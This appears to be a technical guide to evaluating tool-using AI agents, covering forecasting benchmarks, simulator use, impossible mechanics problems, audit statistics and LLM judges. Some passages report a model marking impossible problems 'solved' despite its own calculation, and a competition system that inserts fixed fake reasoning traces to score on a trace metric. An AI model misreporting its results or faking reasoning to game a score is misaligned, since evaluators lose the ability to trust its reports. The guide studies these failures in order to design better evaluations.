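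Without code, the models chose an unsuitable strategy in 33% of answers, compared with about 10% when they had it. But method errors within a suitable strategy rose from 7% with raw data to 24% with code. In one case, the model measured the period of a square wave by counting sign changes. The program ran correctly, but the wave's pattern changed halfway through and no longer crossed zero, so the count missed the new pattern.

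The better arm also depended on the question, which an average over all questions would not show. Raw data gave higher accuracy than code for spotting outliers (74.0% against 64.8%) and abrupt breaks (52.0% against 44.0%), where looking through the values may be enough. Code was better for judging stationarity, or whether the statistical properties of a series stay constant over time (46.0% against 28.0%).

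About 6% of the answers in the code version were not based on code. Their accuracy was 42.0%, compared with 63.7% for the version as a whole. One of these answers belongs in the code version even though every program the model wrote had a syntax error and the model assumed that two series were positively correlated.

### Long forecasts and flattened fluctuations

Current models can produce the wrong number of values when they write a long forecast directly. *GIFT-Eval-CTX* has 10,000 tasks with horizons of 30 to 900 steps. The table gives the share of forecasts with exactly the requested number of values.

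| System | 30–60 steps | 480–600 steps | 720–900 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol alone | 99.9% | 38.9% | 40.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | 99.8% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| MoiraiAgent | 100% | 100% | 100% |

MoiraiAgent is GPT-5.6 Sol with access to Python and the specialised forecaster Moirai-2. It first calls Moirai-2, which returns a forecast of the right length, and then edits that forecast with code. The prompts for the models without tools repeated the required length and included an instruction to count the values before finishing, so an unclear request does not explain the failures.

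The researchers cut forecasts that were too long and padded those that were too short before scoring them. At longer horizons, the error scores for models without tools therefore reflect both wrong-length output and inaccurate forecasting. The next table gives errors relative to a seasonal naive forecast, which scores 1.

| System | History only | History and facts about the future |
|---|---|---|
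| Moirai-2 alone | 0.782 | Not applicable |
| GPT-5.6 Sol alone | 0.953 | 0.565 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | 1.109 | 0.781 |
| MoiraiAgent | 0.782 | 0.497 |

The facts, such as the range of the future values and the time and height of a coming peak, came from the actual outcomes. The right-hand column therefore measures how well a system turns correct information into numbers, not how well it predicts events.

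With history only, MoiraiAgent is assigned Moirai-2's score, so the language model adds nothing there. Given the facts, GPT-5.6 Sol cut its error by 41% without any tools. Python and Moirai-2 together cut the error by another 12%, and by 23% on the longest horizons. No arm used Python without Moirai-2, so it is unclear how much each contributed to this improvement. Code does seem to have helped with precision, as MoiraiAgent met every specified event size on 92.7% of samples, compared with 81.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol alone.

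The choice of tasks also affects the comparison. The researchers kept only stretches that several leading forecasters had predicted poorly, and the facts about local events describe places where those forecasters went wrong. This favours any system that can read the facts. When the systems were given only the history, the selection worked against the forecasters, but all four forecasters tested still beat both language models.

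When MoiraiAgent edited a forecast with code, it often lost the small fluctuations because it moved a stretch of the series to the required level or joined two points with a line. In one series from a business IT system, it replaced two periods of raised values with long plateaus. Its error still fell from 0.389 to 0.224, because the plateaus were at about the right height.

A flat forecast can have a lower error than one that reproduces regular fluctuations. Suppose the next values are 10, 14, 10, 14. A flat forecast of 12 has an average error of 2. A forecast of 14, 10, 14, 10 has the right swing but is one step out, so its average error is 4. Similarly, on an electricity series in *GIFT-Eval-CTX*, MoiraiAgent preserved the regular swings that Moirai-2 had flattened, but its error was 1.052, compared with 0.933 for Moirai-2.

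An evaluator can detect the fault by dividing the average step between neighbouring values in the forecast by the average step in the history. The ratio is zero for a plateau and near one when the forecast fluctuates about as much as the history. A low ratio is acceptable if the task is only to predict the most likely value and the fluctuations are unpredictable, but it is a problem if someone needs the forecast to plan for peaks. Code that ran can produce flat stretches in a forecast, so they are not by themselves a sign that the agent skipped the calculation.

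### Questions lost when a tool is added

An agent can score higher on average with a tool and still miss questions it answered correctly without it. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200*, Zhang, Qomi and colleagues (2026) counted these cases among 200 multiple-choice questions about the chemistry of water and minerals. The agents had to write an input file for PHREEQC, a chemistry simulator, run the simulation and find the answer in the output.

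The last column of the table is a calculation from the accuracies. It gives the number of losses to expect if success with the simulator had nothing to do with success without it:

Expected losses = 200 × accuracy without the tool × (1 − accuracy with it).

| Model | Without tool | With tool | Gained | Lost | Expected losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.0% | 83.5% | 97 | 14 | 14 |
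| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0% | 84.0% | 104 | 10 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.0% | 72.5% | 110 | 19 | 15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.5% | 54.0% | 77 | 24 | 25 |
| GPT-5.1 | 39.0% | 54.0% | 62 | 32 | 36 |

Zhang and colleagues interpret the losses as harm done by the tool, but the numbers are close to those expected. Many of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses, so getting those questions wrong with the tool doesn't mean the model lost an ability. Guessing among four options gives 25% on average, and GPT-5.4 scored 27% without the simulator. It also chose option B 109 times, although B was right only 47 times.

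To get a better count, researchers could repeat the run without tools several times, reordering the options each time, and include only questions that the model reliably gets right. A model that guesses at random has a 0.4% chance of getting a four-option question right four times in a row. Without reordering, a model that always picks B would look reliable whenever B is correct.

Tools can still lower an agent's accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash Preview's accuracy fell from 38.5% without the simulator to 23.5% with it, because it ran out of steps and gave no answer to 150 of the questions. In that version, the tool returned an index to the output, and the agent had to look up each part. When the tool returned the text directly, up to a length limit, accuracy rose to 47.0%. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 also scored 9.5 and 7.5 points higher with direct output. Testing only the index would have led an evaluator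 to underestimate how much the simulator could help these models.

The gains are too large to explain by chance, but they may not come from calculation alone, because the simulator also includes a database of chemical constants. The prompts without tools averaged fewer than 190 tokens per question, too short to contain such a database, so the models had to recall or guess any constant that the question did not state. Asking them to reason step by step changed accuracy by between −4 and +8 points. Testing the models with the constants in the prompt but no simulator would show how much of the gain comes from the data and how much from the calculation.

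### A correct calculation with the wrong conclusion

Giving an agent a code tool cannot help if the agent ignores the tool's output. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, gave 12 models problems about loaded steel beams and spinning disks. In half of the problems, the load or speed was high enough to collapse the beam or burst the disk, so part of the requested answer did not exist and the correct response was to report that.

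In one problem, the stated load was 2.211 times a reference load, but the beam would collapse at 1.701 times. Claude Opus 5 wrote that the load exceeded the limit, but then returned a value for the residual moment in the beam after unloading and marked the problem "solved". A program that checked only the status and format would have accepted the answer.

Claude Opus 5 could do the calculations. Under the ordinary prompt, it solved all 38 valid problems and correctly calculated the physical limit in all ten questions that asked about it separately. But it rejected only 1 of 20 problems with impossible beams and 9 of 18 with impossible disks.

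Access to a Python tool made no detectable difference to how often Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, the two models tested with it, rejected impossible problems. With Python, Claude Opus 5 still accepted 28 impossible problems, and in 22 of these its code had printed a limit below the stated load or speed. In those 22 cases, a log would have shown that the model did the right calculation. The experiment doesn't show whether Python improves accuracy on valid problems, because both models already had perfect scores on them.

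Changing the question helped far more. On a new set of 40 impossible problems, Claude Opus 5 accepted 21 when asked for a full answer, even though the instructions said when to decline. When asked only whether the load or speed could be reached, it rejected all 40 and rejected none of 40 valid ones. If a tool makes no difference, an evaluator should therefore check whether the agent's final answer used the tool's result before concluding that the calculation was wrong.

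### What models can do without tools in late 2026

The strongest models now do long technical calculations with few errors. In Yang and Wang's study, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol solved all 38 valid problems and rejected all 38 impossible ones, although the prompt did not warn them that some problems were impossible. A beam problem counted as solved only if all four requested quantities were within tolerance. The researchers supplied Python only in a separate condition, but they recorded tool steps in some calls to a Gemini model, so the ordinary condition was not a strict test of working without tools.

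Smaller models in the same study did worse. GPT-6-Luna solved 2 of 20 valid beams and 4 of 18 valid disks, and wrongly declined 18 of the 38. One model's result can therefore be a poor predictor of how other models perform, even those of the same generation, and the flat forecast from gpt-5-nano is weak evidence about what the strongest models can do.

Results for forecasting without tools are more mixed. In *GIFT-Eval-CTX*, with history only, GPT-5.6 Sol had 15% less error than the seasonal naive forecast on short horizons but 5–7% more on longer ones. Claude Opus 4.8 had 3% less error on short horizons and 21–33% more on longer ones. But Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, also without tools, forecast training curves far better than Chronos-2 did. Those forecasts covered only eight points, and the general shape of a training curve is familiar.

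Claude Opus 4.8 solved 36 of the 38 valid problems in the mechanics study, but in the forecasting benchmark it almost never returned the right number of values when asked for 480 or more. Writing out hundreds of numbers and solving an engineering problem are different abilities, and failure at one is weak evidence about the other. Newer models have since appeared, so an evaluator should repeat the model-alone arm with the model in use.

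## Combining the checks in one evaluation

Checking a format takes almost no compute, whereas comparing several versions of an agent requires running every task several times. An evaluator with a limited budget can start with the checks that use existing outputs and run the agent again only if those checks are inconclusive. The table lists the checks from least to most compute-intensive.

| Check | What it needs | Extra agent runs |
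|---|---|---|
| Format | The outputs and the schema | None |
| Near-copies of the last value | The outputs and the input series | None |
| Skill against simple references | The true values | None |
| Calls and their results | The harness logs | None |
| Re-running the programs | The logs, input files and software versions | None |
| Diagnostic inputs | New series with known continuations | At least one per series |
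| Versions with and without tools | Every task again | A full set per version |

Before the outcomes are known, the evaluator can look for forecasts that nearly copy the last value by dividing each forecast's distance from that value by the average step in the history. Measuring skill, the reduction in error relative to a reference forecast, requires the outcomes. If the test uses future events to rule out recall, the outcomes may be months away, and diagnostic inputs will give an answer sooner. Logs take little effort to read, but nobody can recover them later if the harness didn't save them.

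The evaluator should write down the schema, the reference forecast and all cut-offs before the first run, so that nobody can choose them later to favour one agent.

### From results to conclusions

The next table assumes that most answers are valid. If many are invalid, the evaluator should fix the format or the token limit first, because the valid ones may come mainly from the easier tasks.

| Near-copies | Skill | Diagnostic items | Logs | Most likely explanation |
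|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many | Near zero | Mostly wrong, repeating the last value | No code | The agent repeats the last value by default |
| Many | Near zero | Mostly right | With or without code | The agent can extrapolate but found little to extrapolate in the real series |
| Few | Positive | Mostly right | Programs reproduce the answers | The agent calculated its forecasts with programs |
| Few | Positive | Mostly right | No code | The agent calculated in text or internally |
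| Few | Positive | Mostly wrong | With or without code | The agent recalled the outcomes or used a simple pattern that suits the real series |
| Few | Zero or negative | Mostly right | With or without code | The agent has a working method that does not suit the real series |
| Few | Zero or negative | Mostly wrong | Programs reproduce the answers | The programs contain a mistake or use the wrong data |
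| Few | Zero or negative | Mostly wrong | No code | The agent guessed or made errors in its working |

If the logs contain code but the submitted numbers don't appear in any output, the evaluator has to find out where the numbers came from before using the table.

### An audit of two invented agents

Agents A and B and all their results are invented. Both agents forecast the same 100 real series and answered the same 40 diagnostic items. The reference forecast is persistence. A forecast's copy distance is its distance from persistence divided by persistence's own error, and a forecast with a copy distance below 0.05 is a near-copy.

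| Result | Agent A | 95% interval | Agent B | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid forecasts | 98 of 100 | 93% to 99% | 91 of 100 | 84% to 95% |
| Near-copies among valid forecasts | 71 of 98 | 63% to 80% | 6 of 91 | 3% to 14% |
| Median skill of valid forecasts | 0.01 | | 0.22 | |
| Diagnostic items right | 9 of 40 | 12% to 38% | 34 of 40 | 71% to 93% |
| Valid forecasts reproduced by re-running | No code run | | 80 of 91 | 80% to 93% |

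A does better on format, but 71 of its 98 valid forecasts are near-copies. A forecast's skill can't be further from zero than its copy distance, so all 71 have a skill between −0.05 and 0.05, and the median of the 98 must also lie in that range. A's median skill of 0.01 therefore adds little information beyond the count of near-copies. It also can't be used to judge the other 27 forecasts, which the evaluator should examine separately.

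A's use of the last value could be justified, because that is the best forecast for a random walk. B's median skill of 0.22 on the same tasks makes this less likely, since it suggests that many of the series were forecastable.

The 40 diagnostic items come from eight templates, with five series each. The templates are trends, cycles, cycles on a trend, and decays to a level, each in a clean and a noisy version. A got eight of the ten trends and one of the ten cycles right, and it got every other item wrong. In 28 of its 31 wrong answers, it repeated the last value. The evaluator can conclude that A usually repeats the last value even when the series has a clear pattern, though it can probably extend a plain trend.

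B got all the trends and all the cycles right, as well as eight of the ten cycles on a trend and six of the ten decays. Re-running its programs reproduced 80 forecasts. Of the other 11, seven came from programs that used random numbers without a fixed seed, three depended on a file from an earlier session, and one contained numbers that no program had printed. These 11 need to be checked individually, but the 80 reproduced forecasts and the diagnostic results together are strong evidence that B calculated most of its forecasts.

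B's median skill leaves out its nine invalid forecasts. If the median covers all 100 tasks and the invalid forecasts rank below all the valid ones, it drops from the 46th lowest valid score to the average of the 41st and 42nd. The evaluator should report this lower figure as well.

### Intervals for small tests

The intervals in the audit are Wilson intervals. If p is the observed share, n the number of items and z = 1.96, the 95% interval is

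[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

For A's 9 of 40, p is 0.225 and the interval is (0.273 ± 0.138)/1.096, or 0.12 to 0.38.

The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), works poorly on small tests. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with known true accuracies and found that with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If an agent got all 40 items right, the familiar formula would give an interval of zero width, as if the agent could never fail, while the Wilson interval would run from 91% to 100%.

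Forty items are enough to distinguish A from B, but too few to distinguish two similar agents. At an observed accuracy of 50%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 15 percentage points either way with 40 items, 10 with 100 and 5 with 400.

Results for one kind of item are even less precise. A scored eight out of ten on trends, with an interval of 49% to 94%. The software that Arawjo (2026) presents in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. An evaluator who wants to know how well A extends trends needs more trend items.

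### Pairing by task

Since both agents attempted the same tasks, the evaluator can compare them task by task. Suppose both agents gave an invalid forecast on one task, only A did on another, and only B did on eight others. Only the nine tasks on which the agents differed are evidence of which agent follows the format more reliably. If they were equally reliable, the invalid forecast on each of those nine tasks would be equally likely to have come from A or B.

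The mid-p version of McNemar's test, a standard choice for paired yes-or-no results, adds the probability of a more lopsided split to half the probability of the observed one, and doubles the total:

p-value = 2 × (1 + 9/2) / 2⁹ = 0.02.

A's advantage in format is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, even though the two intervals for validity overlap. Suppose that only B answered 26 of the diagnostic items correctly, and only A answered one other correctly. The p-value would then be below one in a million.

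### Series that are not independent

The calculations so far treat every item as separate evidence. But an agent that can handle one noisy cycle can probably handle the other four from the same template. Let m be the number of items per template and ρ the correlation between results on items from the same template. As *The impact of clustering binary data on relative risk* (2022) sets out for clustered yes-or-no data, the variance grows by a factor of

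1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With five items per template and ρ = 0.5, the factor is 3, so the 40 items carry about as much information as 13 independent ones. A's interval widens to 8–49% and B's to 59–96%. The intervals still don't overlap, so the main conclusion holds.

Writing more series for the same templates would help little. Twenty series from each of the eight templates would make 160 items but give only as much information as 15 independent items. Sixteen templates with five series each would make 80 items and give as much information as 27 independent items.

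Repeated runs of one prompt are related in the same way. When *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) resampled whole groups of related trials instead of single trials, its intervals for individual models widened by a median factor of 4.1. Real series, such as prices from the same stock exchange, can also move together. With few groups, any adjusted interval is rough. Bowyer and colleagues found that a standard correction for clusters still gave unreliable intervals on small tests.

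### A score that gives nothing for form

A report can list these results separately, but a leaderboard or a training reward needs a single score. If that score gives points for validity, A benefits just from following the format. One way to prevent this is to give the reference forecast a score of zero, so that a valid answer that copies the last value gets no points.

Some tasks should also omit a fact that the forecast requires, so that declining is the right response. For example, a task could ask for the peak of an epidemic but leave out the recovery rate, which the agent needs to calculate it. The table shows one possible way to assign points in a test with 90 answerable tasks and 10 unanswerable ones.

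| Response | Answerable task | Task that lacks a necessary fact |
|---|---|---|
| Valid forecast | Its skill, but never below −1 | 0 |
| Copy of the reference forecast | 0 | 0 |
| Invalid answer | 0 | 0 |
| Abstention | −1/9 | 1 if the agent names the missing fact |

An agent scores zero if it always copies the reference or never returns a valid answer. One that always abstains gains at most 10 points and loses 90 × 1/9 = 10, so its total is at most zero. An agent gains nothing by breaking the format to avoid a negative score, because it could also get zero by copying the reference. The floor of −1 keeps one very bad forecast from dominating the average.

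Diagnostic items can count toward the same score, with one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. Persistence still scores zero because it gets them all wrong. The evaluator should keep these items hidden, give them the same format as the ordinary tasks and generate new ones for each test. A developer who knew the templates could add a rule for each and raise the score without improving the agent's forecasts elsewhere.

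A model that always gives the same answer can score well if that answer is usually correct. *TempoBench* (Holzer, Fishell and colleagues, 2025) gave models the rules of a simulated machine and a record of its inputs and outputs. For each step, the model had to name the inputs that were necessary for the output. At most steps, no inputs were necessary, so the correct answer was "no constraints". A small Llama model that gave this answer at every step scored 78.2%, while the best frontier model scored 79.2%. On a separate set without such steps, the small model scored zero and the frontier model scored 24.1%.

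### When form earns points

Training can unintentionally reward form. A language model learning from example answers is usually scored on every token. If each row of a forecast table has four tokens for the forecast's digits and eight for field names, punctuation and timestamps, a model that has learned only the layout gets two-thirds of the tokens right.

Holzer and colleagues tried to avoid this when they trained models on worked solutions that ended in a JSON answer. Because the JSON was short and had the same structure in every example, they expected a model to spend capacity on reproducing it instead of learning the reasoning. They therefore masked the JSON in most examples, so its tokens didn't count towards the training loss, and trained mainly on the reasoning before it.

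They tested the opposite extreme by training a Llama model on the final answers alone. Its accuracy on grade-school maths fell from 51.0% to 28.9%, whereas training that included the reasoning left it at 49.3%. This supports training on the reasoning. It is weaker evidence for the masking, because the experiment removed the reasoning entirely instead of keeping it and scoring the JSON in every example.

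A competition on function calling in Arabic rewarded form more directly. For each request, a system had to choose a function and fill in its arguments. One track used the score

0.3 × function accuracy + 0.5 × argument accuracy + 0.2 × ThinkRate,

where ThinkRate is the share of answers that include a reasoning trace. Khairallah and Zubiaga (2026), in *QMUL_AK at AISA-ArabicFC*, describe a system, published in October, that deleted the model's own reasoning and inserted a fixed sentence for the chosen function. Its ThinkRate was therefore 100%, which added 0.2 to its score of 0.938.

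Khairallah and Zubiaga acknowledge that the score measures whether a trace is present, not whether it is faithful. Their system chose the right function in 99.4% of test cases, so the inserted sentences don't hide a failure at the task. But a system that did fail could still earn credit under the formula. On the development set, 45 of 545 requests needed no function. A program that always answered "no function" and added a sentence would score about 0.22, and nearly nine-tenths of that would come from the sentence.

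If the organisers want a trace, they can require one without giving it points. To reward reasoning, they would have to test it, for example by changing a step in the trace and checking whether the answer changes.

### Programs that check the agent's work

Evaluators can automate some checks, but an automated check covers only the faults its writers thought of. In *Rules to Tools*, Ning, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents faulty scientific programs to repair. All the agents received written rules, such as an equation the output had to satisfy, and could run Python. Half also received a ready-made program that tested whether the rules were met. A separate grader scored the repaired programs, and passing the ready-made checks earned no credit.

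In the main comparison, agents with the checker repaired the program in 15 of 16 attempts, and agents without it did so in 13 of 16. Each group attempted eight tasks twice, so the 16 results are not independent. On task 77, the agents with the checker succeeded twice and the others failed twice. Without that task, each group succeeded in 13 of 14 attempts. When the researchers resampled whole tasks, the 95% interval for the difference ran from −12.5 to 43.75 percentage points.

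The checker may not have found the fault in task 77, because the original program passed all of the checker's five tests. The successful agents found the problems later with ordinary Python. In a second set of seven tasks, the agents repaired 14 of 14 programs with the checker and 13 of 14 without it, a difference that is also too small to show that the checker helped.

The more useful result for an evaluator is that the checks missed most of the faulty programs. Every starting program was faulty, but the checks flagged only two of eight in the main set and one of seven in the second. In the second set, the same checks had caught all seven faults that the researchers planted to test them. Planted faults can therefore make a checker look far more thorough than it is. Passing such a check is weak evidence that a program is right, although failing one is a good reason to examine the program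 more closely.

### Language models as judges of forecasts

A language model can look for faults that nobody has written a rule for. In *The Forecast Critic* (December 2025), Bhan, Zhang and colleagues gave five models plots of a time series and a forecast, and asked whether the forecast was reasonable. Half of the forecasts were correct continuations, and the rest each had one of four distortions: a wrong trend, a vertical shift, added spikes, or a stretched or compressed time axis.

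The evaluation used F1, which combines the share of bad forecasts caught and the share of flagged forecasts that were actually bad. In a test that mixed the distortions, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 0.88 and a human expert scored 0.97. The models were best at spotting wrong trends and generally caught shifts and spikes. They struggled with stretched or compressed cycles, which the expert found easy. They also often accepted forecasts that omitted a sales spike for an upcoming promotion, even when past promotions had produced one.

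The distortions were easy to see because the researchers kept only the worst three-quarters of them. Also, half of the forecasts were bad, which is unlikely in normal use. Suppose a judge catches 88% of bad forecasts and wrongly flags 12% of good ones. If only 50 of 1,000 forecasts are bad, the judge will flag 44 bad ones and 114 good ones, so only 28% of its flags will be right.

The models disagreed widely about 1,000 real sales forecasts from Chronos, with Llama 4 Maverick flagging 2% and Claude 4.0 Opus nearly 40%. The researchers had told the models to flag only obvious errors because they rejected most forecasts under an earlier prompt. The median error of flagged forecasts was 17% to 74% higher than that of the others, depending on the model, so the flags were somewhat informative. But every model also accepted some forecasts with very large errors.

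The study's four distortions did not include a flat repeat of the last value, so it doesn't show whether a judge would have caught Agent A. In one example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rejected a forecast because it lacked the volatility of the past data. A judge that does this consistently would flag many copies, but it would also reject flat forecasts that are right for noisy series, and it might accept one with realistic but wrong fluctuations. Comparing each value with the last observation takes less computation and finds every exact copy.

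If an evaluator uses a judge, people should label a random sample of the same forecasts. Suppose the judge flags 30 of 100 forecasts. In a random sample of 25 of them, the judge flags eight and people flag four, so the judge's rate in the sample is 16 points too high. The simplest correction subtracts those 16 points from the overall estimate, lowering it from 30% to 14%. The interval around the corrected estimate has to account for the uncertainty from using only 25 labels.

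Judge scores need the correction even when the judge agrees closely with people. Arawjo found that, for many measures of agreement, uncorrected judge scores were most likely to produce a false finding when agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because a consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a small bias towards one agent's style can look like a real difference between the agents.
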